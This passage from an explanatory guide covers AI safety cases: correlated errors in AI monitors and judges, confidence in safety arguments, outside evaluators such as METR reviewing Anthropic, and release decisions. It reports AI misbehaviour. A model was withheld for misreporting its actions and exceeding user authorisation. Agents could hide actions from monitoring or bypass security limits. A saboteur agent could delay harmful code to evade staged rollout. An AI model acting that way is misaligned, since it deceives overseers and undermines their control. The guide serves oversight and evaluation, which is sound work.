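| The monitor comes from the same model family as the system it watches | The monitor accepts the mistake that the agent made | Stage the same incidents with agents from two families, and see whether the monitor misses more from its own |
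| Graders and evaluations rely on models trained on the same data | The grader passes a wrong answer because it learned the same error | Have people grade a fresh random sample, and count the wrong answers that the grader passed |
| One cloud permission controls several barriers | Whoever holds the permission can switch them all off | Use the permission in a copy of the system, and count the barriers that stop working |
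| One team builds a safeguard and checks it | The same false assumption goes into the design and the test | Ask a second team to write tests from the requirements alone, and see what new faults they find |
| One deadline applies to every check | Staff cut several checks short in the same week | Repeat a random few of the last week's checks at full length, and compare the results |

The first two rows have the most research behind them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

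Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A developer that uses its own model to grade its models' tests could therefore get inflated scores.

Buying the monitor from another company may help less than expected. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

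Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, ρ was 0.56, so they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges based on weaker, openly available models had a ρ of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. The formula measures lost information and doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

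Errors were more varied when a panel mixed strong and weak models. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies. If a monitor instead raised an alert whenever any one judge objected, the weaker judges could catch some of what the strong ones miss, but there would be more false alarms.

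Using a different kind of software doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated too. None of these experiments tested whether models can detect sabotage, so Larkfield shouldn't copy their figures into its safety case. But the experiments are a good reason to measure shared misses, even when the safeguards come from different suppliers.

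Two barriers can look separate in a diagram but depend on the same account. Larkfield's monitor and the write protection on its code both accept commands from one administrator account. An engineer logs in to a copy of the system with that account and switches both off within a minute. Larkfield gives each barrier its own account, then checks that no third account can change both.

The RobotCorp case relies on several tools with different blind spots to check the agent's code. Barrett and colleagues list an open defeater against this: "The tools are assumed to be diverse because they were chosen to be." They plan to measure whether the tools miss the same things and to record who wrote each one. If the agent helped write a tool, RobotCorp won't count that tool towards the diversity it needs.

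The effect of a deadline is harder to test for, because it is spread across many small decisions. The dates in the dependency register are a useful start. If Larkfield finished most of its tests in the last few days before a release, and several ran for half the planned time, their agreement is weak evidence. Repeating some of the tests may delay the release, so the head of safety has to set aside time for this in advance.

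### Doubt about the argument itself

These calculations are useful only if the safety case has described the danger correctly. If harmful code can reach customers without going through the three checks, it hardly matters how rarely the checks fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem for risks such as a disaster caused by a particle accelerator. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. The probability that people need for a decision is

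P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A),

where X means that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is not.

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that its argument is unsound. If the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall risk is 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.0051 (roughly 1 in 200).

Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer added safeguards until it could claim a risk of 1 in a million, the overall risk would still be about 1 in 200. Halving the chance of a flaw in the argument would nearly halve the overall risk.

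Nobody knows how often safety cases for AI are unsound, but errors are common in other careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. They also cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Safety cases for AI are newer than this research and few outsiders have examined them, so 5% may be too low an estimate of how often they are unsound.

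To make the estimate easier, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. At Larkfield, the theory might be that the agent can harm customers only through the code it writes. The model would be the list of routes by which that code can reach a product, and the calculations would include multiplying the three miss rates. If Larkfield is 98% confident in the theory, 97% in the model given the theory, and 99.9% in the calculations, the whole argument has about a 95% chance of being sound. Checking the arithmetic again would add very little, so the reviewers should spend their time looking for routes missing from the list.

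Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument can also mean that the risk is lower than stated. But when a case claims a risk of 1 in 10,000, the true figure can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher.

A second argument can reduce this doubt, even though it could be flawed too, if its flaws are independent of the first one's. Suppose Larkfield could also argue that its customers' systems limit the damage any faulty update can do, with a 10% chance that this argument is unsound. The chance that both arguments are unsound would be 0.5%. If either argument alone is enough to keep the risk at 1 in 10,000, the overall risk falls from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,700. But the two arguments can share a false assumption, just as two safeguards can share a cause of failure, especially since the same people will probably have written both.

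### Ways to state confidence

The author still has to tell the decision-maker how much confidence the whole case deserves. The simplest way is to grade it in words, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did with "weak" and "moderate". Words are quick to use and don't suggest more precision than the evidence allows, but readers can interpret them differently. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion, who had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) is meant to reduce this ambiguity by giving each word a range of values with blurred edges, so that software can combine the grades.

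In Assurance 2.0, once the argument has passed its logical checks, the author can estimate a probability for each claim and combine the estimates. The right formula depends on how the claims support the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the three claims are related | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | At least 55% |
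| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| They address the same doubts, so the weaker two add nothing | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 99.7% |

An author who picks the last row without justification can make mediocre evidence look excellent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat independence as a claim that needs its own support. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two were independent, together they would give 99.5% confidence. If the author is only 90% confident that they are independent and sufficient, the combined confidence falls to 89.5%.

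That penalty seems too severe, because the author had 95% confidence from testing alone. The formula in effect gives no credit to either piece of evidence if the independence claim fails. But noticing an implausibly low figure and investigating it is better than silently assuming independence.

A third method is to calculate a conservative bound, by assuming the worst about everything the evidence doesn't cover. Bloomfield (2024) uses a formula much like Ord and colleagues':

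expected failure rate = target × confidence + worst case × (1 − confidence).

If Larkfield is 99% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the worst case is certain failure, its overall chance of failure is at most about 1 in 100, with nearly all of that coming from the remaining 1% of doubt.

A Bayesian version also takes account of experience. Suppose Larkfield is 90% confident that its agent will never take a certain dangerous action, but has no idea how often the agent would take it if it is wrong about that. At first, the worst case is a 10% chance that the agent takes the action on every task. Completing 1,000 tasks without the action rules this out. The worst remaining case is that the agent takes it about once in 1,000 tasks, which is rare enough that it might not have happened yet. The probability that it happens on the next task is then at most about 1 in 25,000.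 This works only if the next task is like the earlier ones, because an agent waiting for a better opportunity could have an equally clean record.

Some probabilities have to come from expert judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise their answers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a version in which language models take the place of all the experts. Others can then repeat the process and read the reasoning, which is often difficult with a human panel. But the models may share errors, as the experiments with AI judges suggest, and repeating the process would then reproduce them. Larkfield could use such a panel to collect doubts, but should ask people for the final estimates.

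The paper also examines a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which has seven components that must all hold. To be 95% confident in that part, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. The paper describes this as extremely difficult to achieve, and a complete case would have many more components.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

Many of these probabilities come from somebody's judgement, and critics argue that writing them as numbers gives a false sense of precision, an objection Bloomfield and Rushby take seriously. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers were very concerned about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. A number can also stay in a document long after people have forgotten how uncertain its author was. In *How do practitioners gain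 confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), one barrier practitioners described was not knowing whether to trust the confidence assessment itself.

A manager who approves a release has judged the risk to be low enough, even if nobody wrote down a figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. If a safety case puts the chance of a flaw at 5%, instead of saying "we are confident in our analysis", a reviewer can ask why it isn't 20% and work out that the overall risk would then be about 1 in 50.

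Developers can also use rough numbers to find which part of a case needs work. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers derive both a program and the method for judging its test results from the same specification, so an error in the specification can make both wrong. Using probabilities they admit are "plucked from the air", they calculate that an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the engineers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against. The comparison suggests that checking the specification may be worth more than running extra tests, though neither percentage means much by itself.

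An author can therefore reasonably use invented numbers to compare options, if each number comes with a range, a reason and the name of the person who chose it. Using an invented number as proof that a system meets a target is much harder to justify. The decision-maker needs to know if a plausible change to one estimate would reverse the decision.

The target also needs a justification. RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues divide this equally between harm with and without human malice, then divide the half without malice equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The fractions add up correctly, but nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident RobotCorp could be of meeting it. Barrett and colleagues list this gap as an open defeater.

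RobotCorp could base its risk target on the harm it is prepared to accept, or on the accident record of its existing robots. It would then have to allow for the chance that its safety argument is seriously flawed. If the target is 1 in 10,000 and the risk with a flawed argument would be 10%, the chance of a serious flaw must be at most 1 in 1,000, even if there would be no risk with a sound argument.

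## Having outsiders check the claims

Most of Larkfield's evidence about its safeguards comes from its own staff. They counted the tasks the monitor read, planted harmful changes in the review queue and timed the responder. Anyone outside the company who reads the safety case has to trust Larkfield that these results are right.

Larkfield can invite outsiders to check its claims. Readers need to know what these reviewers could see and do, because "independently reviewed" might mean that someone spent an afternoon reading the case or three months working inside the company.

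### Five levels of checking

| What the outsider does | What this can verify | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the published case | The conclusion follows from the evidence as described | The evidence is real, complete and up to date |
| Reads the unredacted case and asks questions | The public version leaves out nothing important, and the developer has an answer to each doubt | The answers are true |
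| Interviews staff | The people who do the work describe it as the company does | They know the facts and feel free to share them |
| Inspects raw records | The developer's figures match its logs and test results | The records are genuine and complete |
| Tests the safeguards | A safeguard works on tests that the outsider designed | The tests resemble the real danger, and the developer won't change the safeguard afterwards |

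An outsider who read only the published case could not have noticed that Larkfield's monitor, which was supposed to read every session, missed the overnight jobs. The head of safety, if asked, would have repeated the mistake in good faith. The engineer who set up the overnight jobs might have mentioned them, but only if the outsider had thought to interview that engineer. The billing records would have shown the gap, because they listed tasks missing from the monitor's log. A test would have revealed it only if the outsider had run it at night.

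So testing doesn't replace the other levels. It also can't settle claims about the past, such as whether the developer ever penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning. To check such claims, the outsider needs the training records or access to the people who ran the training.

An outsider who interviews staff and checks records usually sees only a sample of each. If one in ten of the relevant staff knows about a problem, one randomly chosen interviewee has a 10% chance of knowing about it. A random group of 20 has an 88% chance of including someone who knows, though that person must also be willing to mention it. If 5% of the records are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong record about 95% of the time. The outsider has to choose the sample, because a developer could leave out the records that look bad.

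Only the last level can raise a safeguard's status in the dependency register to "tested by others". The other levels can at best confirm that the developer ran the tests it reported.

### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic's summer 2025 sabotage risk report covered harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR reviewed the report from 20 August until late October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal critique by another of its teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below its threshold for autonomy.

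METR also wrote an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that it had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception in its chain of thought. METR was not allowed to publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees see them so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

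Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. An honest company can give a wrong answer if the person filling in the form doesn't know everything that happened in training.

METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had conducted one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because employees who haven't read the official answers can't simply repeat them.

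METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main concern was that the model might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing about them in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests would miss this. METR also thought the model might recognise tests more often than Anthropic allowed for. Anthropic had not explained how it decided which kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model, even though the answer depends heavily on the company's own precautions. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

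METR had to take several of Anthropic's claims on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into each model, which were part of the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. It also relied on Anthropic's statement that it had received no whistleblower reports of breaches related to sabotage risk. METR considered testing the monitors with its own collection of misbehaviour by AI models, but after talking to Anthropic's researchers, it decided that the collection differed too much from what the monitors were meant to detect. It therefore had to rely on Anthropic's evidence of the monitors' accuracy.

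### The reviews of March and October 2026

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared five passages redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found the redactions reasonable overall, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR said the redacted text had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

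METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its main objections were that Anthropic had not studied how far the model's awareness of being tested affected its alignment results, and that Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

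In answering the questions, Anthropic gave METR facts that the risk report had left out. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic human check then suggested that these environments were no more worrying than the others. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could secretly carry out a second task. The flaws had probably made the model look better at this than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

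METR dropped or downgraded several objections because of private answers like these. METR has to trust that the answers were true. The public can't see most of them, so it has to rely on METR's judgement that they were good.

METR published reviews of two versions of the risk report, the original and a revision that Anthropic wrote after receiving METR's comments. The second review omits two significant and six minor issues from the first. METR recommends reading the review of the original version. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see what Anthropic had missed before an outsider reviewed the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

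Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not. METR did review part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version and called their work "relatively lightweight". According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

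This check was less thorough than the one a year earlier, when METR had asked questions and interviewed an employee, even though the models had become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues could check Anthropic's reasoning but had to accept its facts. They disclose this limit and Anthropic's right to veto the review at the top, so readers know how far to rely on it. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions during its publication review.

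### One assessment of four companies

In these reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had written. A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may overlook dangers that the developer never considered. In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR instead assessed for itself whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. It examined what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

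The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company could decide what non-public evidence METR could publish, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

A company with that power could approve the favourable evidence and withhold the rest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives readers some protection against this by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, no company had redacted anything else that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR is in a position to know.

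The findings describe the four companies between 16 February and 16 March. A developer that cites the findings in a later safety case has to show that its models and safeguards are still similar enough for them to apply.

### Evaluators inside the company

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders longer and deeper access. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access is comparable to that of a developer's staff. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

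On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair about access, but a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspection.

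Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, run narrow tests and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the system.

OpenAI gives each of its four evaluators a specific task. Apollo Research is to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. According to ITPro, Goodfire is to analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

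| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | METR needs no approval. Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, and METR can comment on the removals |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic acknowledges that standards for reporting are not yet settled |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Enough for narrow tests | SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission |
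| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | They could publish a broad summary. OpenAI could remove information, and they could not disclose that it had |
| Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Depends on the task, and can include source code, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI expects public reports |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these for the public, because METR chooses what to report and can object if Anthropic removes too much. Anthropic can still remove customer data and legally privileged information, which will rarely matter to a safety case. It can also remove certain details of model architecture, which could matter more because the architecture can determine whether a model's reasoning is readable.

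The summer pilot at OpenAI shows what outsiders can find with deeper access. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. According to CNA, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. An outsider could hardly have found either problem by reading a published safety case. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only the summary was made public.

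Developers worry that evaluators will take valuable information to rivals. OpenAI's precautions, which included devices that never left the premises, were a reasonable response. But a developer can prevent leaks and still let an evaluator disclose that part of a report was removed. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations.

### What redaction costs

METR had far more access to Anthropic for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. From mid-August to late October, it examined internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible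 for about 80% of the increase.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions mattered most for the forecast. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the conclusion. Other experts might interpret the same evidence differently, but they can't examine it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concedes that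 the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the information was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

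The second reason is a good one, because if faster progress is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies to which passage. A developer in this position could let a second evaluator study the hidden evidence separately and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's interpretation.

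METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it left out most of the doubt about a threshold that readers might care about. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

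METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

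Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that relying on evaluators' private judgement would also hold back the field. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and developers rarely make standard claims that an outsider could verify or disprove. In her view, safety standards can't develop if people have to depend on opaque judgement. Other researchers can't find the mistakes in a method, or improve it, if they see only the verdict.

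Her argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards and test results. Few competitors would gain much from learning how many staged incidents a monitor missed, but a description of each miss might help an attacker.

### Who pays, and who else they work for

A reviewer who depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation contract if it wrote a severe report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

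Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to be independent of the company. For example, they should not hold its shares or receive funding from it. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that test. None of this shows that Accenture will do a bad job, and a large firm has a reputation to protect. But a safety case that cites Accenture's findings should mention the firm's relationship with Anthropic beside them.

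METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but it does have ties to them. The companies give it access to models and free computing power, and METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and NPR reports that some people on one METR project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy.

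Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, has alleged that METR's funding can be traced partly to a donor whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos says in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that it has not evaluated the claim, and the head of one of the funders Bass named has disputed part of it. Even if correct, the claim would not show that the money had changed any finding. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including the one about its August report. But a reviewer's donors can have an interest in the outcome, so it makes sense to ask about them as well as about direct payments.

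Complete independence may be impossible for now. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, one of the engineers behind Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. An outsider with no such ties might know too little to find problems.

Developers also have power over evaluators because they control access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator that insists on more time may lose the work to a less demanding one. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that some evaluators have adopted, requires them to disclose the conditions they worked under and any conflicts of interest. This lets readers see when an evaluator was short of time, though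 it doesn't give the evaluator more.

Independence also doesn't ensure that anyone does the work, as QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case showed.

### What the law requires

Most outside checking of AI developers is voluntary. NPR reported in the autumn that no law required outside evaluations, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them for large developers. Illinois's SB 315 is an exception because it requires audits. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

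At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI has said that its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord. But public pressure after the Hugging Face incident would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction.

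If a promise or law requires only that a developer have an auditor, the developer could hire a firm it already does business with, give it four days and a redacted document, and reserve the right to block the report. To be useful, the rule also has to cover the most important terms, which are who appoints the auditor, what the auditor can see and who decides what to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because the companies now have "all the bargaining power".

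### What to ask for and what to leave marked as unchecked

A reviewer will rarely get everything on the following list. When the developer refuses a request or there isn't enough time, the reviewer should report the consequence listed in the right-hand column.

| Ask for | State in the review if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The exact model, safeguards and version of the case under review | Whether the findings apply to the system now in use |
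| The full text, with every redaction marked and explained | Which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see |
| Written answers to an assurance checklist, which staff can read and correct | Which assumptions have only the developer's word behind them |
| Private interviews with staff whom the reviewer chooses | How many people the reviewer interviewed, and who picked them |
| Raw logs and test results, sampled by the reviewer | Which figures nobody outside has compared with the records |
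| Permission to test the safeguards, and to test them again after repairs | Which safeguards and repairs no outsider has tested |
| Enough time to finish the planned work | What the reviewer left out |
| The right to publish, and to disclose any redactions | Who could block or edit the review, and what they changed |
| Details of payments, shares, other business and personal ties | Which conflicts of interest remain |

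Most importantly, reviewers should state what they did and did not check, because readers tend to assume that an expert who signed a review checked everything in it. METR's statements of scope are a good model, since each is only a few lines long.

Larkfield's reviewer might write that she spent 15 working days at the company, compared a week of billing records with the monitor's log, and tested the stop button 20 times. She ran out of time to plant harmful code changes herself, so she relied on Larkfield's result that its engineers catch 40% of disguised sabotage. Larkfield paid her and removed two passages from her report, neither of which affected her conclusions. In the dependency register, the stop button moves up to "tested by others", while the code review stays at "tested by the owner".

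## Deciding, and keeping the case valid

Larkfield's dependency register now records who tested each safeguard and what they found. The head of safety must use it to make one of four decisions about the coding agent.

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Proceed | The evidence supports the claim for the whole planned use |
| Proceed with narrower access | The evidence supports a claim about a smaller use |
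| Fix and retest | A safeguard failed or has no evidence behind it, and the developer knows how to improve it |
| Stop | Nobody knows how to make the use safe enough at an acceptable cost |

OpenAI made decisions of all four kinds in August and September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some training and tests of the Astra model met new security standards, while many other jobs stayed paused until engineers had upgraded their environments. Models in the research clusters could run code again, but only through a more limited route. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hopes to train the same base model further.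 OpenAI also abandoned another model after it reached the internet during training.

Before each test, a developer should write down which results would lead to which decision, because a bad score is easy to explain away afterwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes performance levels, set in advance, at which a model may have reached a higher risk tier. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

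Before planting harmful changes in its review queue, Larkfield decided that the agent could work on every product only if pairs of engineers caught at least 90% of disguised sabotage. The pairs caught 15 of 30 cases. The three automatic checks together missed about one harmful change in 100, but most of the changes used to test them were adapted from published flaws and may have been easier to find. The head of safety can't approve the agent for every product, and has to see whether a narrower use is possible.

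### Critical dependencies that remain unverified

If the case still relies on a critical safeguard that nobody has shown to work, the developer can replace the safeguard, limit the damage its failure could do, or accept the doubt for a fixed time. It makes sense to try them in that order.

Larkfield has already replaced the skill test by disconnecting the sandbox, and an engineer can check the disconnection by looking. A replacement as hard to verify as the skill test would achieve little.

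The code review is harder to replace, so Larkfield limits the damage instead. Its products have 5,000 customers, and a harmful update might cost each of them $20,000, or $100 million in total. Larkfield restricts the agent to a reporting tool that draws charts for 200 customers. If every check failed, the loss would be about $4 million, below the $10 million in the top-level claim. The claim would hold unless the loss reached $50,000 per customer.

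This works only if the reporting tool can't change customers' other systems, so the register gets a new row for that assumption. The assumption is easier to test than the code review, because an engineer can inspect the tool's permissions and try to exceed them.

Larkfield had also considered letting the agent work on everything and sending each update to 200 customers first, then to the rest a week later. That would limit the damage from a mistake that shows up quickly. But a saboteur could write code that does nothing harmful for a month, by which time all 5,000 customers would have it.

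Some doubt about the reporting tool remains after the engineers have tested it. The head of safety accepts this as a residual doubt and records it as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The tool may have a route into customers' other systems that the engineers did not find |
| Reason for accepting it | Two engineers and an outside reviewer searched for a week and found none |
| If the doubt is correct | The loss could exceed $10 million |
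| Owner | The head of the platform team, by name |
| Expires | 28 February, or earlier if the tool gets any new permission |
| On expiry | The agent can no longer submit code |

The owner has to be one person with the authority to withdraw the agent's access, because a committee can easily postpone the decision until its next meeting. The last row is as important as the date, because people will stop noticing the date if nothing happens when it passes, but somebody will notice if the agent stops working.

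OpenAI's framework similarly requires the company to document why it accepts the risk from a model and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

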